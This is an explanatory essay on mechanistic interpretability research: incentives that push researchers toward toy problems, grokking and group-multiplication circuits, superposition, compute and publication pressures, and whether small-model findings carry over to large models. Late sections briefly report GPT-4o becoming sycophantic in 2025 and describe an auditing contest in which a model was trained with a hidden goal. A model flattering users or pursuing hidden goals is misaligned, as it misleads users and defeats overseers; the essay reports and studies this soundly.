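John Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, described how a field could drift toward easy problems even if newcomers began with good judgment. He imagined two new researchers who start out through MATS, a similar program or a short grant. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows even when someone has tampered with the sensors people use to check it. Bob works on debate, in which AIs argue with each other and a person judges. After a few months, Alice understands why her problem is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to AI governance. Bob has some small, tangible results, so he stays and funders keep paying him.

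An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose 50 people start on easy problems and 50 on hard ones. After three months, 80% of the first group and 20% of the second have results, and only those people stay, leaving 40 and 10. A second round with the same odds leaves 32 and 2, although nobody has changed their mind about which problems matter. If longer grants gave people on hard problems a 50% chance of having results by the first review, 25 of them would remain instead of 10. Short projects make the selection harsher, but any deadline that comes before the hard work produces results would cause it.

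Wentworth added that people may turn away from hard problems before a funder gets involved. Another imaginary researcher, Carol, reaches the central difficulty, sees nowhere to start, and goes back to something easier within seconds. She can justify this afterward, for instance by saying that partial progress is still useful. A ten-week deadline would also give her a fairly respectable justification.

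Wentworth admits that easy problems could be the right ones under this model, but he assumes they aren't and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. Many of his critics dispute that assumption. One reviewer of the post wrote that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible prioritization by tractability, while accepting that streetlighting is sometimes a real problem. The reasoning is that a project's expected value is roughly the importance of the question times the chance of progress, so a question ten times as important is a worse choice if the chance of progress is a hundred times smaller.

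This defense works only if the easy question matters at least somewhat. If explaining how GPT-2 small picks a name contributes nothing toward understanding dangerous systems, a high chance of success doesn't help. Shlegeris could argue that REMIX mattered because he expected its practical lessons to carry over to more advanced models. Whether they did depends partly on whether circuits found in small models recur in larger ones. Wentworth's critics also pointed out that theorists disagree about which problems are hard and important. One guessed that researchers had lost about as much by persisting with doomed or irrelevant approaches as by choosing easy problems. Another thought Wentworth was far too confident that work on debate leads nowhere, and also thought that researchers like Alice may give up at the first serious obstacle.

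Wentworth also blamed recruitment. He thought most newcomers came through student clubs in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and lacked the technical background to see how to approach the hard problems. He wanted to recruit people at about the level of a physics postdoc and have them form a mostly separate community. He was wrong about the newcomers at MATS, at least. An organizer replied that only about 20% of fellows in the previous four or so programs had been undergraduates, and that about half of those accepted were working professionals. Student safety groups ranked sixth among the main sources of applicants, behind personal recommendations and posts on X.

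A professional with ten years of experience still has to show results when the grant runs out, which weakens Wentworth's proposed solution more than his selection model. Selection does seem mild at the end of the main MATS research phase, since most fellows continue into the extension even when they are far from publishable results.

The pressure may come later, when fellows apply for their own grants. One critic argued that a newcomer with a fresh view of the problem would do better with $30,000 and a year to think alone, because MATS would push them toward popular topics and then straight into grant applications. The MATS organizer defended the program, citing its mentors and the criticism fellows get from peers. But he agreed that fellows have to compete for grants too early, and wanted some of them to have one or two years of funding to explore without a six-month deadline.

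## The case for starting with small models and toy problems

Defenders of toy models think easy problems are worth choosing because solving them helps with harder ones later. Researchers can hope to understand all of a very small network, which nobody can do with a large one. They also design the task themselves, so they can check an explanation against a known answer. If a method fails on a network with a few hundred neurons, it is unlikely to work on one with billions of parameters.

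Defenders of small models and toy problems often point to older sciences. Mendel worked out rules of heredity from peas because he could cross them and count the results. Researchers can run controlled experiments on mice that nobody could do on patients, even though many drugs that cure mice fail in humans.

Some forum replies to Casper's complaint about toy tasks were more practical. They argued that toy problems are easy to retry, isolate one difficulty at a time, and let immature methods improve before anyone commits many resources to them, and that researchers can drop whatever doesn't scale. Casper accepted that basic insights can be valuable, but he saw no clear trend toward practical tools after six years of research on circuits.

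Small models can also be studied more thoroughly. *Which Circuit is it?*, a series of toy-model experiments, points out that researchers can sometimes list every possible subcircuit of a toy network. This is impossible for GPT-2 small, whose 144 attention heads alone allow more than 10⁴³ combinations.

### Addition on a circle

The best-known success is a transformer that Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained to add whole numbers modulo 113 in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. It had one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons, and its task was to give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the example 55 + 71, which ordinarily equals 126, so the answer is 13.

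There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, and the network trained on 30% of them. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 56 comes after 55. It soon answered all the training questions correctly but got most of the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen questions rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

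Nanda and colleagues found that the network places the numbers on a circle and adds their angles. The number n goes to the angle

w·n, where w = 2πk/113

Here k is a whole number called the frequency. For k = 14, the number 55 is at 92/113 of a full turn, and 71 is at 90/113. Adding these gives 182/113, or one full turn plus 69/113. Since a full turn returns to the same point, the sum lands at the position of 13, which is the remainder when 55 + 71 is divided by 113.

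The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine. To add two angles, it uses identities from school trigonometry, such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

The attention heads and neurons approximately compute these products. The last step gives every possible answer c a score that is roughly a weighted sum of

cos(w(a + b − c))

over several frequencies. For the right answer, a + b − c is zero or a multiple of 113, so every cosine equals 1, its largest possible value.

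A single frequency would leave little room for error. With k = 14 alone, the wrong answer 21 would score 0.998, almost as much as 13. The network mainly uses five frequencies, and some of them rule out 21 (the totals here give each frequency equal weight, which is a simplification):

| Possible answer to 55 + 71 | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
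| 21 (wrong) | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

This formula explains 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores sharply increased the network's loss, a measure of its error. When the researchers kept only those five, the loss fell by 70%, so what they removed was mostly noise. They could also describe what the neurons do, which Wang and colleagues could not do for the apple sentence. A single frequency accounted for most of the behavior of 433 of the 512 neurons.

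### Progress before the jump

Once the researchers knew which five frequencies mattered, they could go back through training and watch the circuit form, using two measures. Restricted loss is the network's error when they keep only those frequencies, so it falls as the circuit improves. Excluded loss is the network's error on the training questions when they remove those frequencies, so it measures how well the network can still do by memorizing.

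| Epochs | Phase | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on unseen questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Memorization | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| 1,400–9,400 | Circuit formation | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
| 9,400–14,000 | Cleanup | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

During the middle phase, the network's performance barely changes while it gradually switches from memorized answers to the circuit. Performance jumps later, when weight decay, a training rule that pulls weights toward zero, removes what is left of the memorized answers. The networks didn't grok without weight decay or a similar constraint.

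Measures like these might give early warning that an AI system is about to develop a dangerous ability, but so far they are better at explaining a jump after it happens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism, then apply them to earlier stages of training. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would happen, and they needed a lot of manual work to analyze one small network.

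Still, the result led to a theory that made predictions. If a memorizing circuit and a general one compete, and weight decay favors the more efficient one, a network that has learned to generalize should go back to memorizing when training continues on much less data. Researchers confirmed this prediction in 2023 and called the effect ungrokking. Their experiment tested a theory of how networks work, as Leventov had asked for, and did so on a toy problem.

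Nanda was an independent researcher when the paper came out. He wrote that the investigation would never have happened without mentorship from Anthropic's interpretability team. The project therefore owed more to his time at the company than to a short program, but MATS fellows could build on it.

### From addition to shuffling cards

Understanding one toy network completely is of limited use if the next network does the task differently. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) tested the universality hypothesis, that different models learn similar features and circuits when trained on similar tasks. They argued that if the hypothesis is true, insights from small models will carry over to the leading ones. If it is false, they wrote, researchers may still learn some general principles from small models, but should put more effort into automated methods that work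 directly on the models they care about.

The project started with a conversation at a party. Sam Marks, who was part of that conversation, contributed the central idea, and Bilal Chughtai carried out the project at MATS with Nanda as his mentor.

They generalized addition to groups. In mathematics, a group is a set of things that combine according to certain rules. The 120 ways to shuffle five cards are one example. One shuffle followed by another is always equivalent to a single shuffle, which the network has to predict. Unlike in addition, the order matters.

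Mathematicians can represent each shuffle *a* as a matrix ρ(a), a square table of numbers, so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining shuffles. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network works in three steps:

1. It looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. It multiplies them to get ρ(ab), the matrix of the combined shuffle.
3. It scores each possible answer c by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes c and the trace is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal.

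If c is the right answer, undoing c after applying a and b returns every card to where it started. The product of the matrices is then the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For addition modulo 113, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the circle method is a special case of this one.

Chughtai and colleagues trained networks of two designs on seven groups, four times each, and concluded that all of them used this method. But a group has several basic representations, and networks differed in which ones they learned, how many, and in what order, even when the design and the data were identical. They called this evidence for weak universality and against strong universality, since the family of possible circuits was predictable but the circuits a particular network learned depended partly on chance.

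This supports a modest case for starting with small models. Researchers could hope to learn from small networks what kinds of circuits to look for, but would still have to examine each large model to see which ones it has.

### Three explanations of the same networks

Later the same year, in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the setup for shuffles of five and six cards and reached a different conclusion. Except in one very simple case, they found no sign that the networks multiply matrices. They thought the networks instead track sets of shuffles called cosets, such as all the shuffles that put card 1 in fifth place.

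Suppose one neuron checks whether two shuffles, one after the other, move card 1 to fifth place. It gives the five places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. It takes the value of the place where the first shuffle puts card 1, then subtracts the value of the place whose card the second shuffle moves to fifth. If the first shuffle puts card 1 in second place and the second shuffle moves the second card to fifth, the result is 2 − 2 = 0 and the neuron stays silent. If the second shuffle moves the fourth card to fifth instead, the result is 2 + 2 = 4 and the neuron fires, which rules out card 1 in fifth place. Twenty-five checks of this kind, one for each pairing of card and place, are enough to identify any shuffle.

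A ReLU neuron also outputs zero when the sum is negative, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed to respond to those cases. Stander and colleagues therefore tried replacing the ReLU with the absolute value, which responds to both positive and negative sums. The networks kept their perfect accuracy and their loss went down, which the matrix account gave no reason to expect.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) did part of the work for *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* at MATS. They concluded that both earlier accounts were incomplete. Each neuron used a single representation, as Chughtai's team had reported, and responded to cosets, as Stander's team had reported, but neither account explained precisely how the neurons combine to produce the answer. Wu and colleagues found more structure in the weights and proposed an explanation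 that covered both observations.

They also tested each explanation in an unusually strict way, by turning it into a program that calculates a minimum accuracy the network is guaranteed to reach. Checking all 14,400 pairs of shuffles would give the exact accuracy without any understanding of the network, so a program based on a good explanation should guarantee a high accuracy in less time. Across 100 networks trained on five-card shuffles, the program for the new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them and took about a third as long as checking every pair. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half the networks, and the researchers claimed to understand only about half. The program for the coset explanation guaranteed nothing for any network, though they warned that it may have set the minimum too low.

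Wu and colleagues also found a problem with a standard kind of evidence. Stander and colleagues had supported their account by intervening on the networks. Wu and colleagues ran the same interventions on a network that could not have been working that way, and the results still tended to support the account. Interventions can apparently support a wrong explanation, and this would be much harder to notice in a language model, where nobody knows the right one.

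Addition turned out to be more complicated too. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes a 2023 finding that transformers can learn it in two ways, nicknamed the Clock and the Pizza. The Clock is the method of adding angles. In the Pizza, the network averages the two points on the circle and works out the answer from that average. Changing the training settings can change which method a network learns, and some networks use both.

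McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that the two are versions of one strategy, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, several numbers below 91 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both. In their account, each neuron fires for a set of candidate answers that includes the right one, and the sets together identify it. They found this pattern in networks with one to four layers. The networks look more alike under this description partly because it leaves out the details on which they differ.

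*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) proved that, for any finite group, training drives each neuron toward a single basic representation. This explains a pattern that Chughtai's team had only observed. The proof covers two-layer networks that square their inputs instead of using a ReLU and train on every possible question, so it doesn't explain how a network learns to answer questions it hasn't seen.

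Both sides can use this history. Researchers could discover their mistakes because they had every input, exact mathematics and networks small enough to retrain a hundred times. But even with these advantages, three teams gave three different explanations of the same kind of network in under two years. Stander and colleagues wrote that being confident in one's conclusions was "incredibly difficult" even for these small networks, and they expected real models to be harder. If an explanation of a language model has passed only weaker tests than the ones used on these networks, there is little reason to be very confident in it.

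### Toys at well-funded companies

Researchers with more time and money also chose to study toy models, which suggests that short deadlines weren't the main reason for using them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) had sixteen authors, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic was training its own large language models, but the team still studied toys, such as a network that stores five features in two numbers by arranging them in a pentagon.

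The researchers used a toy model because nobody had a list of the true features in a language model, so nobody could count how many it stored or check whether they overlapped. In the toy model, the researchers chose the features themselves, as well as how often each one occurred and how much it mattered.

In one experiment, a network had to compress 20 features into five numbers, with each feature 70% as important as the one before. Without the final ReLU, the network represented only the five most important features, no matter how rare the features were. With the ReLU, it represented more than five as the features became rarer, and the less important ones were the first to overlap.

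A smaller case shows how much the rarity of features matters. Suppose a network has two equally important features and only one number to store them in. It can store the first and always give the same best guess for the second. Or it can store both in opposite directions, as x₁ − x₂, and use the ReLU to recover whichever is positive. The second method is perfect if only one feature is present, but if both are, they partly cancel. With values of 0.8 and 0.3, the network stores 0.5 and returns 0.5 and 0, an error of 0.3 on each.

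Let p be the probability that a feature is present, and let its value then be anything from 0 to 1 with equal likelihood. The average squared errors, with no offset in the second case, are

keeping one feature: p/3 − p²/4

storing both: p²/3

At p = 0.1, the loss is about 0.031 for keeping one and about 0.003 for storing both. At p = 1, the losses are about 0.083 and 0.333. Storing both is better until p reaches 4/7, above which keeping one is better.

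As a feature becomes rarer or more important, a network's best option can switch abruptly from ignoring it to storing it in a direction that overlaps with those of other features, or to giving it a direction of its own. Elhage and colleagues found these switches in trained networks as well as in their calculations, and called them phase changes, by analogy with physics.

They cautioned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks," but the paper gave researchers a specific hypothesis to test on language models.

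Google Research's *Do machine learning models memorize or generalize?* also starts small, reverse engineering a tiny network that groks, and acknowledges that it isn't yet clear how to apply the techniques to the largest models.

Neither team had to finish within ten weeks on a laptop, so these examples count against blaming short projects for the field's interest in toy problems. They don't show that the field chose the right problems, and newcomers may have studied toy problems partly because Anthropic did.

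### Whether researchers move on to larger systems

The argument for starting small assumes that someone will later extend the work to larger models. Researchers did this with superposition, and in under two years they went from testing sparse autoencoders on artificial features to using them on a commercial model.

Research on group operations has mostly stayed with toy models. Chughtai and colleagues suggested studying universality in more realistic models, but the follow-ups by Stander, Wu, McCracken and He all examined small networks on the same family of tasks. This work may be worthwhile as mathematics or as a way to test methods. It is weaker evidence that toy models lead to an understanding of larger systems, because three years of increasingly precise work improved explanations only of the toy models.

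Nanda has defended toy models but also criticized how people use them. In a 2023 interview, The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, he described detailed research proposals about toy models that never include checking whether the same thing happens in real language models, which he called a crucial mistake. The same year, he told the AI safety podcast AXRP that how well insights from small models hold at larger scales was partly an empirical question, and that researchers did not yet have much data on it.

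Adding that step to a proposal is easy, but carrying it out may mean starting over with a messier model, with no known answer to check against. Someone who has just explained one toy network can probably get another result sooner by changing the task slightly.

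## What universities and AI companies reward

People who blame incentives for the field's choice of problems start by noting that anyone who needs another result soon has reason to change a toy task slightly and solve it again, even if they have plenty of time. Doctoral students have years and company researchers have no fixed end date, but both depend on other people's opinions of their work and can study only the models they can access and run.

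If deadlines push researchers toward easy problems, giving them more time should help. If rewards do it, more time should change little as long as the same people judge the results in the same way. Nobody seems to have run a clean comparison, and it would be hard to do, because universities, companies and fellowships differ in nearly every respect:

| | Universities | AI companies | Fellowships |
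|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Typically four GPUs for days at a time | Large clusters, though access varies by employee | Up to $16,000 a month on MATS technical tracks |
| Model weights | Public models | Public models and the company's own | Mostly public models |
| Time | Six months for a master's thesis, years for a doctorate | No fixed end, but priorities can change quickly | 10–12 weeks, often with a longer extension |
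| Publication | Conferences and journals | Company websites, conferences or nowhere | Forums, preprints and conferences |
| Secrecy | Little | Staff review work before release | Little, apart from worries about speeding up AI |
| Career reward | Degrees, faculty jobs, tenure | High pay, influence over products and safety | A job or a grant |
| Who judges | Supervisors and peer reviewers | Managers, colleagues and sometimes customers | Mentors, then employers and funders |

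### What a university researcher can run

Computing is the easiest of these differences to measure. In the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues, 57% of the academics used GPUs to analyze models, and 66% rated their satisfaction with their institution's computing 3 out of 5 or lower. One reported waiting up to three days for a GPU, and another said waits were much longer before deadlines. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), an older survey of language researchers, found that students had the fewest GPUs. Of the 229 people who answered, 15 had access to more than 100 GPUs each and together accounted for 86% of the total.

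How much this limits interpretability depends on the experiment. To study a finished model, a researcher needs enough GPU memory to hold it. Each parameter usually takes up two bytes, so a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 gigabytes, before counting activations. Here is what fits on four RTX 3090s, a fairly cheap GPU, and on four A100s:

| Model size | Memory for parameters | Four RTX 3090s (96 GB) | Four A100s (320 GB) |
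|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million (GPT-2 small) | 0.25 GB | Fits | Fits |
| 7 billion | 14 GB | Fits | Fits |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | Too large | Fits |
| 405 billion (largest Llama 3.1) | 810 GB | Too large | Too large |

A shortage of GPUs can't explain why an academic would choose GPT-2 small, since even the cheap machine can hold a model more than fifty times its size. The shortage does help explain why academics avoid the largest public models and seldom train their own. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that four A100s could train the 1-billion-parameter version of Pythia in 18 days with carefully tuned settings, or 41 days without them. The 6.9-billion-parameter version would take 170 days even with tuning.

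They think this leads the field to check its claims less carefully. For example, researchers at first credited much of the success of CLIP, a model that links images and text, to its training objective. It took three years for controlled experiments to show that the objective mattered less than they had thought.

Shared machines help, but some universities use them much more than others. Campus clusters typically have a few hundred high-end GPUs, according to *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of a US science funding workshop. The federal NAIRR pilot, which provides computing for AI research, supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. But Allen and Taufer point out that researchers at the most research-intensive universities made up about 71% of the users of national computing resources from 2014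 to 2023 and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time.

Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, offered another way around the problem with the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that keeps large public models loaded on shared machines. A researcher describes an experiment in a few lines of code using the NNsight library, which turns the code into a graph of the activations to read or change. The server inserts the graph's steps into the model's normal computation and returns only the results the researcher asked to save. Several people can use one copy of a model at the same time, so they don't each need 810 gigabytes of memory. In one example, setting three neurons in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to 10 makes it produce "lie" instead of "truth".

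The NDIF team also looked at 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test where guessing gives 25%. Much stronger public models were available, so the team suspected that engineering and infrastructure were partly to blame. That explanation is plausible for models with hundreds of billions of parameters, but less so for Mistral 7B, which was released in September 2023, scored about 60%, and fits on a single cheap GPU. Habit and the wish to compare results with earlier papers probably explain some of the gap too.

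### Reviewers and the conference calendar

Universities reward publications, which in machine learning are mostly peer-reviewed conference papers. Even people who like academia often complain that reviewers want new algorithms and undervalue careful tests of existing ones. In interpretability, such a preference would favor someone who proposes a new kind of sparse autoencoder over someone who checks whether the old kind works.

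Some academics think the system also favors small questions. In *Publish or perish* (2023), David Krueger, an AI professor now at the University of Montreal, urged AI safety researchers outside academia to publish at machine learning conferences. One commenter defended the basic idea of peer review but hated academic publishing, partly for "the pressure to stick to tiny clearly solvable problems". Another thought that aiming at a conference would halve the amount of useful work on some projects, and do more damage still if it changed the choice of topic.

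These are opinions from a forum, not backed by measurements. But critics make almost exactly the same complaint about tiny problems in ten-week programs, and here it concerns doctoral students, who may have five years. Conference deadlines split that time into short periods. If deadlines are the main pressure, longer fellowships won't do much to change what fellows study.

Peer review can also miss wrong explanations. Two contradictory explanations of the card-shuffling networks both passed it, and resolving the contradiction required a new study of the networks, which is far more work than most reviewers do. Reviewing is hard and unpaid, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that overworked academics increasingly hand it to ChatGPT, which the machine learning conference ICML has condemned.

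Academics get freedom in return. According to *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia and Coordination*, Krueger's group at Cambridge had no fixed research agenda, and he tried to let his seven doctoral students drive their own research. A MATS fellow usually joins a mentor's line of work instead.

### Krueger's choice of academia

Krueger had also received plenty of advice to join a company. In *AI x-risk reduction*, Krueger (2021) explained why he took a faculty job instead. His main argument was that professors can train more researchers. He guessed that a professor can produce about ten new researchers in five years, compared with about three for someone in industry. If those researchers trained others at the same rate, ten years would yield a hundred researchers through academia and nine through industry, though most students never become professors.

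He also valued tenure and the freedom to speak out, since he expected companies to resist rules that threatened their business. He admitted that his dislike of coding and preference for managing people influenced him too. The biggest uncertainty was how soon very powerful AI would arrive, because training students takes years to produce results. He thought academia would look clearly better within five to ten years, so only someone confident that AI would arrive sooner should prefer industry for that reason.

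One commenter said that many people in language processing thought almost all the important work of the previous three years had come from industry. On that view, a professor's only real contribution might be training students who then leave for companies. Krueger answered that academics could work with companies or lobby for government money. He also said he was more optimistic than most people about toy problems. He may well be right, but the belief is also convenient for someone whose employer can't supply large models. Resources could shape a field's opinions this way, as well as its experiments, even if everyone is honest.

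### What companies offer and what they want

Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to join a company to work on the best models. Companies also pay far more. The average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. The companies' advantage in access to models is less certain, because some company employees say they have little more access than academics do.

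Students can work at AI companies as interns. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* mentions the internal clusters of Google, Meta and Nvidia, but warns that researchers can't always publish or share the work they do there. So a student who needs results for a thesis has a good reason to choose a small public model over a large private one.

Company researchers can publish without peer review. Anthropic posted its 2023 work on sparse autoencoders on its own website, while Cunningham's group published its own at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Anthropic's work had more influence, so its researchers don't seem to have lost much by skipping review.

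Researchers at AI companies may also have their work reviewed for how it makes the company look. A former OpenAI employee told the publication Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff checked papers and blog posts for anything unflattering, and that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances. The process "definitely shapes what projects people are even willing to take on", the former employee said, because nobody wants to spend months on something the company won't release. This is one anonymous account of one company, and it isn't specifically about interpretability. A paper about how a model adds numbers is presumably easier to clear than one showing that a product deceives its users.

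David Bau, who spent 20 years making products before becoming an academic and helped build NDIF, argued in *Freedom and Purpose* (2025) that this was bound to happen. When money is plentiful, he wrote, a company's research group can look like a university department with a bigger budget, but when competition gets harder, companies give up freedom to protect their resources, whereas universities accept less money to stay free. He thought AI companies had already made this change, and that researchers who once picked their own topics now had to keep secrets and work on whatever creates economic value. Anthropic's detailed publications about Claude's internals don't fit this description very well, at least so far.

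### Pressure to be useful

Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, told the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2025 that any tool for monitoring a deployed model has to be cheap, because an expensive one could double Google's budget for running Gemini. Companies' need for cheap monitoring favors simple tools like probes. Cunningham, whose fellowship project was on sparse autoencoders, has since shown at Anthropic that probes work well on leading models, even for spotting serious requests for help with bioweapons or cybercrime.

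In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda described how his whole team gave up ambitious reverse engineering late in 2025 and turned to proxy tasks, which are measurable problems on current models that stand in for important safety problems. He admires results like the one from a contest at Anthropic, where researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it. A team with access to a sparse autoencoder won easily.

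The reason Nanda gives for the change is that the attempt to understand networks fully hasn't worked out very well, not that Google wanted results. He had pursued that goal for years with no ten-week deadline, and he changed course when he revised his idea of what counted as success. That fits the incentive view better than the project-length view, even if the new standard came from the researchers and not from their managers.

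Startups also have to satisfy customers. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, had just over 40 employees when it raised $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation in early 2026. In Latent Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, Goodfire's head of product said the company had always looked for research directions by asking customers, and researchers at other companies, what wasn't working. For Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, Goodfire built probes that detect personal information word by word before it reaches outside providers. The probes had to work in both English and Japanese, and Goodfire couldn't train them on real customer data.

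Unlike completing the sentence about Bob and Alice, a task like this has no simple algorithm, and somebody will notice if the probe fails. Goodfire has also steered Kimi K2, a public model with about a trillion parameters, in a live demonstration. But its researchers went back to GPT-2 small when they wanted to check a new method against a known answer, so commercial pressure hasn't removed the reasons for using small models. That pressure also gives researchers no reason to study questions that no customer has.

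Some academics would like more of this pressure. Potts (2025), who works at Stanford, wrote *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic organized. He asked researchers to study problems that matter, not only toy problems that show how a method works. He wanted more methods that improve models directly, and he wanted the field to diversify away from AI safety because he couldn't point to a success there. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed from its behavior, and OpenAI fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, neither step required analyzing the model's circuits. Nanda and Potts both want useful research, but their advice would lead students to quite different projects.

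### Why fellows still need papers

After a fellowship, most people need a job or a grant, so they have to care about what universities, companies and funders want. At the end of MATS's winter 2023–24 program, over 60% of fellows still named their publication record as an obstacle to their career. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which makes it hard to publish at one during a ten-week research phase. But mentors thought that 77% of the fellows they assessed could have a first-author paper at a top conference within a year, and that 41% could get an offer from a company's safety team.

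A fellow in this position does well to choose a public model, a familiar task with earlier results for comparison, and a finding that reviewers will recognize as new. A variation on the Bob and Alice circuit offers all three. Trying to explain how a model chooses between "is" and "was" might take a year and leave the fellow with nothing to submit. A program twice as long would make the second kind of project more feasible, but employers would still compare its fellows with people who had published twice in that time.

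The survey doesn't show that anyone changed topics for this reason. It also covered every research area at MATS, although about half of the cohort's final presentations involved interpretability. Needing a paper also has benefits, since it makes people finish their work, explain it to strangers and find out what others have already done.

Papers may be losing value as credentials. In *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era*, Raffel worries that AI agents can now produce mediocre papers with almost no human effort. If employers come to assume that an applicant's papers took little work, a long publication list will help fellows less, and a mentor's recommendation may count for more.

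### Forum posts and missing citations

While the mechanistic community still wrote mainly on forums, some of its members opposed any formal publication because they feared that their findings would speed up dangerous AI. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite a 2023 post on this question by Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*. But Hobbhahn and Chan also argue that publishing gets newcomers noticed by employers, makes organizations look more legitimate to funders, and leads researchers to check their findings more carefully.

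In his own post that year, Krueger recounted conversations with researchers who didn't publish. They told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and finally that they were too busy and nobody wanted to write them. He concluded that this was an incentive problem and funders should insist on readable results. More cynically, he added that not publishing protects researchers from competition, because outsiders have to come to them to learn about the area.

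Several readers disagreed. One wrote that anyone can follow a link to a forum post, and that people more likely find academic formatting and review tedious and so exaggerate the effort involved. A former neuroscientist preferred the forum because experts argue about a post publicly within days, whereas they discuss a journal article in private. But another reader warned that work on a forum can feel like progress when a reviewer would quickly see that somebody had already done it.

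Two cases show that this risk was real. Redwood's causal scrubbing resembles earlier research by Geiger, Icard and Potts, and a reader commenting on Casper's *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research* asked why the safety community hadn't engaged with it. One of the method's developers replied that the team knew the earlier work well and thought its own was importantly different, but had apparently forgotten to cite it. Similarly, Nanda's guide credited activation patching to a 2022 paper, while Saphra and Wiegreffe trace it to two papers from 2020. They also note that popular guides to the field often begin their reading lists in 2021 or 2022, so a newcomer who followed one could miss the earlier work entirely.

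Members of the community offered other defenses. One argued that groups working on the same subject normally develop their own vocabulary. Another said they rarely found academic interpretability useful but admitted they had not read very widely, which makes the judgment hard to rely on. Nanda conceded that mechanistic researchers had started submitting to general machine learning conferences but still mostly avoided specialist language conferences. They had stayed away partly because of restrictive rules on preprints, which the Association for Computational Linguistics has since relaxed.

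The two groups have moved closer together, partly because both wanted the same students and money. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe academics adopting the word "mechanistic" because students need advisors and funders need people to fund. One professor they cite found that people who hadn't yet started a doctorate were most excited about mechanistic interpretability. Calling their work "mechanistic" was an easy way for academics who had been studying attention heads since 2019 to recruit these prospective students.

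By 2025, people commonly used "mechanistic" in its widest sense. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) deliberately includes earlier research on language and vision, and the collection of open problems by Sharkey and colleagues has coauthors from AI companies, universities, nonprofits and MATS. *What did scheming mech interp mean pre 2023* observes that people now call the original goal of reverse engineering "ambitious" mechanistic interpretability. This broad usage makes it harder to measure the field's growth and what the short programs achieved, because a count of papers with "mechanistic" in the title will include research that academics would have done anyway under another name.

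## Whether findings from small models held in large ones

If findings from small models also hold in large ones, the field lost little by studying so many small models, whether because of short deadlines, the need for papers or cheap hardware; otherwise, researchers spent years explaining systems that hardly anyone relies on. So far, the answer depends on the finding. Researchers found one well-known circuit again in bigger models, but on a task that small models can already do. Sparse autoencoders run on very large models, but simpler tools often beat them, and researchers are again disputing superposition, the main reason for building them.

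### The same circuit in bigger models

Wang's team found its circuit for sentences about Mary and John in a single model, GPT-2 small. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues looked for it in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, all trained on the same text. Each model comes with 154 copies saved during training, so they could also check whether the circuit changed as each model trained.

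Patching heads one by one would have been too slow for so many copies, so the team used gradients to estimate how much each connection in a model mattered. They then searched for the smallest set of top-scoring connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

The 70-million-parameter model never learned the task. The models with 160 million parameters or more solved it in much the same steps as GPT-2 small. To check each step, the researchers removed the heads they expected to matter and compared the effect with that of removing every head that could have affected the step. The expected heads generally accounted for more than half of the full effect, and for more than 70% at the last step, where the model copies one name and suppresses the other.

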